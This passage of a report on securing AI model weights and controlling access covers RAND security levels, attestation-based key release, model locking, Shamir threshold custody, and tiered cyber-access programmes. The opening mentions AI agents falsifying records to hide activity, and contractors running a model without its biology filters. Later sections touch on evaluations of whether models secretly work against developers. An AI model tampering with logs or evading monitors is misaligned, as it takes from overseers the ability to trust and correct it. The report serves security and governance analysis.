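Finally, the custodian keeps logs of key requests, jobs and transfers. OpenAI's agents found ways to falsify records during the Hugging Face attack, so the logs belong on a system that neither the model nor its operators can alter. Somebody also has to read them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's programming interface and used models outside their assigned work. One of those models, Mythos Preview, ran on this route for about two weeks without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes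 of learning about it from an outside tip, but the route had already been open for several weeks. The contractors didn't take any weights, and didn't need to, because they could already use the model.

### RAND's five security levels

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues gave the field a common scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the American research organisation RAND published in 2024. It ranks a developer's defences by the attackers they could probably stop:

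| Level | Attackers the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular of a report its chief executive co-wrote, counts 38 distinct ways to attack the weights. The report estimates how feasible each attack would be for each kind of attacker. A developer with excellent encryption could therefore still rate poorly if an attacker could bribe a technician or tamper with a delivery of chips.

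Security assessments cited by the Financial Times in December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level 3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that this came from two unnamed people and that Reuters could not verify it. Anthropic did little to deny it, saying that countering advanced state-backed threats would take more investment and cooperation with government, according to ProtoThema. OpenAI said that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

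Level 5 is much harder to reach. Thiergart and colleagues describe the attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years ahead of public knowledge, with a budget of up to $1 billion. They want developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Buildings and chips take years to design, so preparation has to start well before the decision. Thiergart and colleagues also doubt that private companies can vet their staff thoroughly enough without government help. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort towards the same goal. The document by Thiergart and colleagues is a voluntary first draft. They thank OpenAI's security chiefs and Google DeepMind's former security chief, among others, but being thanked does not imply endorsement.

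Developers' promises are looser. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the company's original 2023 policy required stricter safeguards, including safeguards against theft of the weights, if a model passed a certain level of capability. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July and relies heavily on a "Frontier Safety Roadmap", risk reports and external review of those reports. According to Anthropic's list of changes, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, has been able since April to request such a review and approve the choice of reviewers.

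In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation, considers it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. GovAI also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Eleven other companies have similar frameworks, and lawmakers have built on these. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but lets them choose the level of security. A customer or a foreign government could learn a good deal about a developer's intentions from these documents and still not know which attackers the developer can stop.

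RAND's scale for weights also leaves out the methods and know-how behind models, which a thief might want too. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (RAND, 2026) sets out a separate five-level scale for these. Nobody can put know-how into one encrypted file, because it is spread across code, messages and people's heads, and a short conversation may be enough to pass it on.

### Releasing a key to an approved machine

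Sometimes a developer wants its model to run in a building it does not control. For example, a bank may refuse to send its records to the developer's servers, while the developer refuses to hand over weights the bank could copy. To address this, the confidential computing company OPAQUE published the Weight Custody Manifest in September 2026, an open specification, still in preview, for keeping weights encrypted until the customer's machine has shown that it meets agreed conditions.

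The machine shows this by attestation. When software starts in a trusted execution environment, the hardware computes a measurement, which is a digital fingerprint of that software, and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, an article by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, and Pogorelec describe the process, which runs roughly as follows:

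1. The developer and the custodian sign a manifest. It identifies the weights, lists the measurements of approved software, and states which hardware evidence the machine must supply.
2. The customer starts the software in a trusted execution environment, which requests access from a key broker, the service that the custodian runs to release keys.
3. The broker replies with a challenge, a value that it will accept only once. This prevents anyone from reusing old evidence.
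4. The hardware signs a statement that ties together the challenge, the software's measurement and a temporary public key. The AI chip supplies its own evidence if the manifest requires it.
5. The broker checks the signatures, confirms that nobody has revoked the certificates behind them, and compares the measurement with the approved list.
6. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it. Only the environment that supplied the evidence can open it. If anything differs, the broker sends nothing.
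7. The software decrypts the weights and starts answering requests. It has to renew its permission at set intervals, and if the permission lapses, it must stop and erase the key.

Without the temporary key in step 4, an attacker could pass the challenge to an approved machine, forward that machine's genuine evidence to the broker, and collect the weights' key on an ordinary computer. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) traces the remedy to Knauth and colleagues, who tied attestation to a secure connection in 2018. The same paper gives a reason to check what a system protects: Slalom, a 2019 design, kept users' inputs private but exposed the model's weights to the untrusted processor that did much of the calculation.

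OPAQUE, the company promoting the standard, says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. It also says that two independent builds of its software produced identical output across 5,948 files. Matching builds help anyone confirm that the published code matches the program they are running, but they do not test the security of the design.

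The public demonstration tests less, since it runs the broker and the customer's software in one ordinary program, with invented evidence and a placeholder key. When Siddique supplied an approved measurement, the program released the key. When he supplied a changed measurement that was not on the approved list, it refused. The code also passed all 91 cases in the accompanying test suite, but these too use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the AI chip. The results show that the rules work as written in the code, but not that a real chip keeps the weights secret or that a real machine erases its key when permission lapses.

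Approved software can also be unsafe, since a measurement only identifies a program. Siddique warns that an approved program with a function for exporting weights still has that function after attestation. Somebody has to read the code before adding the program to the approved list, and again after each update.

The hardware is a more serious limit. Physical attacks on confidential computing chips exist, and if an attacker has extracted a chip's signing key, the broker can't tell the attacker's signatures from the chip's. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports that chipmakers have favoured low overhead over resistance to physical attack. Thiergart and colleagues note that manufacturers exclude such attacks from the threats they design against, and that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still depend on the server's main processor to isolate their memory. They also found no protection in current chips against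 an attacker who extracts data through a series of individually permitted operations.

This matters a lot for the Weight Custody Manifest, because the customer it is meant to restrain owns the building and can open the server. The manifest seems good enough for a bank that has signed a contract and would suffer if caught stealing, but it would be a poor basis for sending a model with dangerous capabilities to a hostile government. A custodian that runs the same chips in its own guarded data centre has less to fear from physical attacks and can use attestation mainly against hackers and its own staff.

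### Locking a model during training

The Weight Custody Manifest takes effect after training, when the developer already has a usable copy of the weights, but an outside custodian might want control from the beginning. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) discusses a proposal called model locking as part of a plan that would let governments pause dangerous training.

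In model locking, a secure processor sits between each AI chip and the outside world and encrypts any weights that leave the chip. The developer can train and test the model on these chips. To run it elsewhere or publish it, the developer needs a decryption key from a third party, such as a regulator, a treaty organisation or a group of safety evaluators. The third party would assess the model before deciding whether to release the key.

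Locking the weights would address a weakness of ordinary escrow, in which the developer deposits one copy and keeps another. The developer would have no usable copy to publish, and a thief who copied the files from its servers would get only encrypted data. But the developer could still run the model internally, and Al Ramiah and colleagues say that locking would not prevent the developer itself from misusing the model.

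Nobody can buy suitable chips yet. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that the research will take one to five years. Manufacturers would then have to build the chips, and governments would have to require them for large training runs. Inspectors would also need to check that developers were not training on older chips without locks. The Weight Custody Manifest requires much less because it uses hardware that cloud companies already rent out, but developers can decide not to use the manifest.

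In *OML*, Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) consider a model that anyone may download but that works properly only with the owner's permission for each request. The user sends the owner a coded form of the request and gets back a token. The model answers normally with a valid token and poorly without one.

The token check has to be built into the model's calculations so that removing it would ruin the model. If the program only checks the token and then runs an ordinary model, the user can delete the check. Cheng and colleagues prove that such a built-in check is possible if indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique that hides how a program works without changing what it does, can be applied to these models. The technique is currently far too slow for programs that large.

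They also prove that no such scheme is perfect against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers. For a more limited attacker, they show that a close copy becomes possible once the number of authorised answers N reaches

N ≥ C(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

where d measures the complexity of the model, ε is the average squared error the attacker will accept, δ is the chance of failure, and C is a constant. Accepting twice the error cuts the sufficient number of answers to about a quarter. The number could still be enormous for a large model, but an attacker may be content with a rough copy of a few valuable abilities, as in the distillation that Anthropic alleged.

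The working version that Cheng and colleagues built, OML 1.0, is more modest. It puts hidden fingerprints in the model so that the owner can detect unauthorised use afterwards and impose a financial penalty. They call this "next-day security". Detection after the fact may be enough for collecting fees, but it would come too late if someone had used the model to attack a hospital.

### Splitting the key

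Model locking makes the key holder very powerful. A single holder could release the model secretly, block its release for bad reasons, or lose the key. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to authorise a release. Threshold custody does this by dividing the key among n holders so that any k of them can reconstruct it. The standard method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, needs only school algebra.

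Suppose the key is 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The calculation uses arithmetic modulo 11, which works like a clock with the numbers 0 to 10: after 10 comes 0 again, so 15 becomes 4. Whoever sets up the scheme chooses a random slope, here 4, and uses the line

f(x) = 7 + 4x (modulo 11)

The key is the line's value at x = 0, and no holder receives that point. The first holder gets f(1) = 11, which becomes 0. The second gets f(2) = 15, which becomes 4, and the third gets f(3) = 19, which becomes 8.

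Two points determine a line. The first and second holders see the line rise from 0 to 4 in one step, so its slope is 4. Going back one step from the first point gives 0 − 4 = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. The second and third holders find the same slope, and going back two steps from the second point gives 4 − 8 = −4, which is again 7. The first and third holders see a rise of 8 over two steps, so they also get a slope of 4 and an answer of 7.

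One holder alone learns nothing about the key. The second holder knows that the line passes through 4 at x = 2, but so does a line with key 0 and slope 2, and one with key 9 and slope 3. One line fits for each of the eleven possible keys, and all are equally likely. Real systems use enormous numbers instead of 11 and, if k holders must agree, a curve that takes k points to determine. Because this protection doesn't rest on any unsolved mathematical problem, new codebreaking methods would not help someone with too few shares, although they might help against the encryption of the weights themselves.

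The choice of k is a trade-off between a leak, in which attackers get enough shares to rebuild the key, and a loss, in which too few holders remain to rebuild it. If attackers compromise each holder independently with probability p, and each holder is independently unavailable with probability q, then

P(leak) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n

P(loss) = Σ C(n, j) qʲ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ, for j from n − k + 1 to n

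Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i holders out of n. With three of five holders needed and p = 5%, there are ten ways for exactly three to be compromised, which together have a probability of 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.113%. Adding the much smaller chances of four or five gives about 0.12%. With 5% for both p and q, the results are:

| Holders needed | Leak | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
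| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real rates for an institution guarding a frontier model. They show why requiring every holder's consent is usually a mistake. It makes a leak almost impossible, but one bankruptcy or one stubborn holder is enough to lock the model. In this example, if any three of five holders can unlock the model, a leak and a lockout are each over forty times less likely than with a single holder.

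That improvement depends on the holders failing independently. Suppose three of the five are in the same country, and there is a 5% chance that its government orders them all to hand over their shares. The chance of a leak rises from 0.12% to about 5.1%, slightly higher than with one holder. If the government instead forbids them to cooperate, the other two cannot open the model. Even with only two holders in that country, the chance of a leak is about 0.8%, because the government would need just one more share. Similarly, one flaw could expose all the holders who use the same cloud company or the same model of security module. A group that wants the benefit of five holders has to spread them across countries and suppliers, which makes meetings slower and disputes harder to settle.

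The holders also need to know that there is still something to unlock, so they would want regular proof that the encrypted file survives.

### The decision behind the key

These tools enforce a release decision but don't ensure that it is a good one. A key broker will send the key to any machine that meets the signed conditions, even if the people who signed them misjudged the model. Three of five key holders could follow their procedure and unlock a model that nobody had tested properly. Cryptography can prove who consented, but the holders still need test results, expertise and a rule for settling disagreements.

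The holders also need to be careful about how they unlock the weights. If three holders combine their shares on an ordinary computer, whoever controls that computer gets the whole key and can decrypt the weights and keep a full copy permanently, even if the holders meant to allow only an afternoon of testing. Changing the key the next day would not help, because the copy would already be decrypted.

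A safer method combines threshold custody with attestation. Each holder checks the evidence from an approved machine and encrypts its share of the key so that only that machine can read it. The machine assembles the key internally, runs the model, and lets the tester send requests without receiving the weights. The holders must still trust the chip, the approved software and the people with physical access to the server. But if the software works as intended, they can end the test by refusing to renew permission.

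## Staged access for customers, evaluators and researchers

A custodian that keeps a model on its own servers can let people use it without giving them the weights. It can admit some groups before others and let each group do different things. The procedure usually has five steps:

1. The custodian tests the model and decides which of its abilities are dangerous enough to restrict.
2. It admits users, who typically have to prove their identity, describe their work and show that they can protect their accounts.
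3. It chooses what each user may do. One user may get a model that refuses very little, another may find dangerous requests blocked, and a third may receive only finished results, such as a software patch.
4. It keeps records of what users do and looks for abuse.
5. It widens access, leaves it unchanged or revokes it.

The fifth step works best if the custodian says in advance what evidence would persuade it to admit more people. Otherwise, outsiders can't tell whether the restriction is temporary.

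OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text fairly convincingly. The company feared that people would use it for spam and fake news, so in February it published only the smallest version, with 124 million weights. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full one, with 1.5 billion weights, in November, when it reported seeing no strong evidence of misuse. By then two researchers from Brown University had published a replica. Because anyone could download and keep the weights, OpenAI couldn't have reversed any of the stages.

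Later proposals relied more on hosted access, and Toh and Jain summarise two of them. Under Toby Shevlane's "structured access", the developer offers a model through a controlled interface, where it can enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke accounts. Irene Solaiman describes release as a gradient that runs from fully closed, through staged release, hosted access and downloadable weights, to fully open. The schemes of 2026 mostly keep to hosted access and vary who can use the model and which safeguards apply.

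### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to give defenders a head start with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The eleven launch partners included Google, NVIDIA and the Linux Foundation, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. All participants used the model through servers run by Anthropic or a cloud company, and could scan both their own code and open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

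Anthropic chose these partners itself and at first described its criteria only in general terms. The criteria became clearer on 2 June, when it admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners it could affect more than 100 million people. The new partners included suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could start.

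Anthropic never planned to open Mythos Preview to everyone, but it would release other models of the same class once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to test these safeguards on a less capable model. The condition is sensible but loose, because Anthropic did not specify how often the safeguards could fail and would decide for itself when they were good enough.

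### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built the safeguards a general release would need and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Later pairs have followed this pattern, including the 5.1 versions, as Anthropic explains in *Made with Fable 5.1*.

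Fable 5 blocks some high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology and sends them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). The safeguards include classifiers, programs trained to recognise dangerous material. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic tested them extensively against jailbreaks.

The two announcements may be consistent, because Fable's safeguards could be solving an easier problem. Anthropic said in June that the hard part was making safeguards both strong and precise, since attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things. Fable doesn't have to tell them apart if it blocks work that could serve either, but defenders then have to apply for Mythos.

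For most other users this seems a small sacrifice. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, and attributes the gap to tasks in which Fable's safeguards intervened. This is one test, reported by the seller, and the average doesn't show which users are most affected. Anthropic told biologists and chemists that they would have to stay on its Opus models for the time being, because Fable would still block professional questions about biology and drug development. By November they could apply for Mythos 5.2 through a separate verification programme.

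On 6 October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* set out a more detailed scheme for security professionals, with three tiers. The lowest, Defense Access, covers work such as analysing malware and checking whether a suspected flaw is real. Individuals can apply with a government photo ID and a description of their work. Organisations must also give their registration details and confirm that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys at least every seven days.

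Red Team Access is for people who break into systems with the owner's permission, and its entry requirements are much stricter. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. It must also run background checks and control the devices its staff use. Specialized Access is for teams that test systems like those that run power grids and transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews each application for this tier with the US government. The company moved existing Glasswing members into the tier without making them apply again.

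The programme has limits even for approved users. Anthropic allows up to 75 people per organisation in the Red Team tier and 25 in the Specialized tier. It forbids some uses in every tier, including extortion and damage to physical equipment. It normally keeps users' data to look for misuse, with exemptions for some organisations, and can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

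From 15 December 2026, even the lowest tier no longer permits long-lived keys. This closes a gap, because anyone who steals a key gets the access that came with it. The Next Web reported that the contractors who reached Mythos Preview without its biology filters had obtained such a key.

### OpenAI's Blue and Red tiers

OpenAI admitted far more people at the start. A week after Glasswing began, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that its Trusted Access for Cyber programme would grow to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. They would get a version of GPT-5.4 trained to be more permissive about cybersecurity.

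In August OpenAI divided the programme, by then part of a product line called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general models with fewer safeguards for defensive work. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measures how much difference this makes. The company made a set of advanced requests, such as ways around a login or methods of gaining an administrator's powers, and counted how many each model completed:

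| Model and tier | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The Blue tier switches off filters around the model, but Sol still refuses nearly all of these requests because of its training. GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses hardly any, so in the Red tier OpenAI depends heavily on admitting the right people and noticing if one of them misbehaves. The weights of GPT-5.6-Cyber would also be especially useful to a thief.

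On 1 September OpenAI judged that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines this level as the ability, with the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company gave full use of these abilities to a small group of "alpha testers". According to Fortune (2026), they included the US government and companies in the trusted access programme, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations. Outsiders therefore couldn't check whether it had chosen suitable testers.

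By the end of November ordinary customers could use GPT-6 Astra with standard safeguards, while OpenAI reserved the less restricted forms for approved organisations. The two companies' tiers then looked like this:

| Tier | Who can apply | What the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Defensive work that ordinary safeguards may block |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests and exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw |
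| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems and research into the most severe techniques |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and some older models |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with a further approval | OpenAI's newest specialised cyber model |

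To join Blue, an individual needs a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, which is a small device that proves the right person is signing in. OpenAI also considers the risk, the intended use and "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". It warns that buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

OpenAI moves models to wider tiers without giving a fixed condition for doing so. On 21 November it still limited Astra's reduced refusals to Red customers but was working on extending them to Blue. Nine days later, Blue users could also have them if their organisation had Red approval. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra still required Red for everyone. New models may therefore start in the strictest tier and become more widely available over time, although OpenAI has not promised this.

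### Evidence of benefit and of leaks

By early June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic rated high or critical. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The developers patched both flaws. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and Google confirmed and fixed a high-severity one.

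The patches are the best evidence, because someone other than the model's developer had to accept that each flaw was real. The total of 10,000 is harder to interpret. Finding a flaw protects no one until its owner fixes it and users install the fix, and Anthropic said in June that checking, reporting and patching had become the bottleneck. Neither company has shown how many attacks its programme prevented, which would be very difficult to measure. Still, if rivals were going to have similar models within six to twelve months, as Anthropic expected, even a slow start on the repairs was valuable.

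Staged access has also leaked, as the contractors' use of Mythos Preview shows. Identity checks should make it harder to open fraudulent accounts like those Anthropic alleged were used for distillation. They do less to stop a dishonest employee at an approved company, who has a legitimate account under a real name.

### Evaluators

Customers use a model for their own work, while evaluators check whether the developer's claims are true. Evaluators may therefore need unreleased versions of the model, training data and records of past failures, which the developer has commercial and legal reasons to keep private. The developer also usually chooses its evaluators.

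Even government testers can get too little access, or get it too late. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute could not verify how well the final safeguards on GPT-5.5 worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. That may well be true, but the institute had not been able to test the safeguards properly itself. Evaluators need the version that customers will receive and enough time to test it before launch.

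OpenAI went further in November 2026, when it signed agreements with four outside evaluators, partly to meet its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes "deep access" that can include training checkpoints, source code, training and test data, monitoring systems and conversations with the responsible staff. Each evaluator gets what its own project requires:

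- Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will see selected models, some of them unreleased, along with training data, behaviour that OpenAI has flagged and records of how the company intervened. It will assess whether the models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR, which measures what AI agents can do, will carry out two assessments of alignment and monitoring. They concentrate on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards.
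- Transluce, a research laboratory that builds tools for examining AI, will study OpenAI's own alignment tests and look for gaps in them.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will analyse them during training to help with debugging and alignment.

The terms of publication are less clear than the terms of access. OpenAI said that reports would follow, but Goodfire is the only one of the four for which ITPro mentions a specific plan to publish. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers and also publish what it discovers. The main question for all four is whether OpenAI can delay a report or remove an embarrassing passage. A company has good reasons to cut details that would help a thief or an attacker, but if it can also cut anything else, the public learns only what the company is willing to admit.

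Goodfire's role also differs a little from an inspector's, because Goodfire will help improve the OpenAI models it examines. This may make it more useful to OpenAI and give it a better view of the training, but it will also be judging work it has contributed to. METR's and Transluce's assignments look closer to an audit.

Evaluators also add to the security problem. Anyone who can read source code and checkpoints is an insider, regardless of who employs them, so the developer has to vet them and log their work. But an evaluator isn't very independent if the developer can use these security rules to remove them for findings it dislikes. An agreement could require the developer to state a security reason for any removal and let an outside arbitrator review it.

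### Lessons from genomic data

Medical researchers have long worked with restricted files. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs dbGaP, a database that links people's genes to their health. A researcher who wants individual-level data submits an application describing the project, and a senior official at their institution co-signs it. An NIH committee then checks that the project fits what the participants consented to. Approval lasts a year, after which the researcher must report back and renew it. Approved researchers can download the data to computers that meet the NIH's security rules.

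UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on about half a million volunteers, also reviews each project and makes the researcher's institution sign an agreement. For years it sent researchers copies of much of the data. In 2024 it began requiring them to work on its own cloud platform instead, where it has more control over what they take away.

These systems have failed in ways that matter for AI. In 2008 Nils Homer and colleagues showed that someone with a person's DNA profile could use a study's summary statistics to tell whether that person was in the study. The NIH had wrongly classified these statistics as safe to publish openly. It moved them behind its access controls but could not retrieve the copies that people had already downloaded. Ten years later, it reconsidered the risk and reopened most of them.

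Approved users have also broken the rules. Cleveland State University dismissed a professor in 2022 after the NIH found that he had misused dbGaP data in research on race and intelligence. Sanctions eventually stopped him after the application process had failed to do so. In 2024 the Guardian reported on hidden-camera footage in which members of a group promoting race science claimed to have obtained UK Biobank data. UK Biobank said it had found no evidence that they had.

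A custodian could copy most of this procedure for a hosted model, but less of it for a model that users download:

| Step | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the applicant and the project | Works | Works, but only before the download |
| Making an institution share responsibility | Works | Works |
| Keeping the work in a secure environment | The custodian's servers provide it | The user has to provide it |
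| Monitoring | The custodian can read requests and answers | The custodian relies on reports from the user |
| Ending access | Immediate | The custodian can demand deletion but cannot confirm it |
| Punishing a breach | Loss of access, and possibly a lawsuit | The same, if the custodian can identify the culprit |

Locked weights on attested hardware, as in OPAQUE's design, could restore some control over a downloaded model, as long as the chips' protections hold. Hidden fingerprints like those in OML 1.0 might help trace a leaked copy to its recipient if the custodian put a different one in each copy, but neither method would undo the leak.

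Sanctions work fairly well in genetics because the people with access have careers to protect and their universities want to keep their NIH funding. A bank or a hospital would also have a lot to lose. A foreign intelligence service that applied through a front company would have little to lose, and it would need to succeed only once. AI applications are also harder to review. The NIH's committee can compare a project with the consent forms, but no such document limits what a general-purpose model can do. For a dangerous model, UK Biobank's newer arrangement is the better precedent, because researchers work with the data where it is held. Letting vetted applicants download a model makes sense only if the custodian could tolerate an eventual leak.

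### Proposals for common tiers and small research models

Each company's tiers apply only to its own products. Özcan and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that, because developers had no common standard, one could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. They proposed that developers open a model only as far as they had shown it to be safe.

Toh and Jain's proposal of September 2026 is more specific and has three tiers. Models for learning would be deliberately limited and could have open weights. Models for exploration, which researchers and businesses use, would have registration requirements and usage terms that become stricter as capability rises, and some could be downloaded only after vetting. Frontier models would be available only to vetted organisations, with no public downloads.

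An independent body would rate each system on capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its intended use and safety record. The system's tier is the highest that any of these ratings indicates:

T = max(T_capability, T_autonomy, T_domain, T_use)

Suppose a company offers a coding tutor to schools. Its intended use suggests tier 1 and its ability suggests tier 2, but it can also work for long periods with authority to act on outside systems, which suggests tier 3. The tutor goes into tier 3, the highest of the three, so that a developer cannot get a dangerous model into a low tier by describing it as educational.

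The rule may be too strict in other cases. Toh and Jain put any system offered for operational use in aviation or finance in at least tier 3, which, read literally, would include a simple program that schedules aircraft cleaning. The rule is also hard to apply to Mythos, which is for a small group of specialists, and Fable, which is for the public, because they share the same weights. If the tier depended on the weights alone, the public would lose Fable. It makes more sense to rate a hosted model together with its safeguards, and a downloadable model by what it can do after someone removes its safeguards.

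Under another proposal, the developer of a restricted model would also publish a much smaller version, trained with similar methods and data, for outside researchers who need weights but not the dangerous abilities. They could use it to study how training produces deception, for example, or to test a method for reading a model's internal calculations, and then ask the developer to repeat the most promising experiments on the full model. The research group EleutherAI did something similar in 2023 with Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes with checkpoints from throughout their training, although it had no restricted model to protect.

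The developer would have to train the small analogue without the hazardous material and without distilling the restricted model, or the analogue might acquire some of the dangerous abilities. Publishing it would also reveal something about the developer's methods. The more serious objection is that some behaviour appears only in large models, and a small one may be too weak to deceive anyone in ways worth studying. Failing to find a fault in the analogue would therefore be weak evidence that the original lacks it. But a fault found in the analogue would give researchers a good reason to look for it in the original, and the drawbacks of publishing the analogue would be small compared with what they might learn.

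### Who gets left out

Private companies now help decide which defenders can use the best tools, and Axios describes this as a new centre of power in cybersecurity. All eleven of Glasswing's launch partners were American. Large firms find it easier to provide certificates, audits and a team for background checks, and a firm with early access can advertise it to customers. The companies that grant access also have money at stake. Fortune reports that OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue.

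Nationality can matter even when an applicant is competent and honest. Anthropic considers an organisation's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. The US government helps review the top tier, which is likely to benefit its allies. A water company in a country with poor relations with the US may be just as vulnerable as one in Ohio, and its customers do not deserve worse protection.

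Defenders of the arrangement reply that the large firms maintain software everyone uses. If Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, a small clinic in a country outside the programme gets the patch too. This is a strong argument for giving these firms access first, but it is weaker for custom software, which the launch partners never see, and for organisations too poor to keep their systems up to date.

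The companies have also tried to reach smaller defenders. Individuals can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access, and the company aims to answer within two days. It gave $4 million to open-source security organisations in April and, in August, announced another $35 million in credits for work on open-source projects. Businesses can get some of the benefit without approval to use the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the company's Claude Security product runs Mythos 5 in the background and gives customers a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but customers cannot ask the model for an attack. OpenAI likewise lets approved partners build its cyber models into their products and services.

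Selling a restricted model's results instead of access to it is probably the best answer so far, because customers get protection without gaining the power to attack. But the company that controls the model remains just as powerful. When Anthropic began using Mythos 5 for Claude Security's scans in August, it offered those scans only to customers on its Enterprise plans, and every customer still depends on Anthropic, which can change the terms.

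Publishing the weights would end the developer's control over who can use the model, but attackers would get it at the same time as defenders, who need time to install patches. A more promising remedy is to keep the model on the developer's servers and let someone else decide who may use it. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with public and private members might be the ideal place for this kind of security work in the medium term. In December, Anthropic was still deciding whom to admit, with the US government taking part in reviews for the highest tier.

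## Government licensing and the power to stop a release

A government can control the release of a model without holding its weights if the law makes developers ask permission first. Licensing of this kind has long existed in other industries. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States applies to the Food and Drug Administration, which examines the results of clinical trials and aims to decide within about ten months of accepting the application. The agency can refuse if the company hasn't shown that the drug is safe and effective, but it has to explain why, and the company can ask for a hearing and then go to court.

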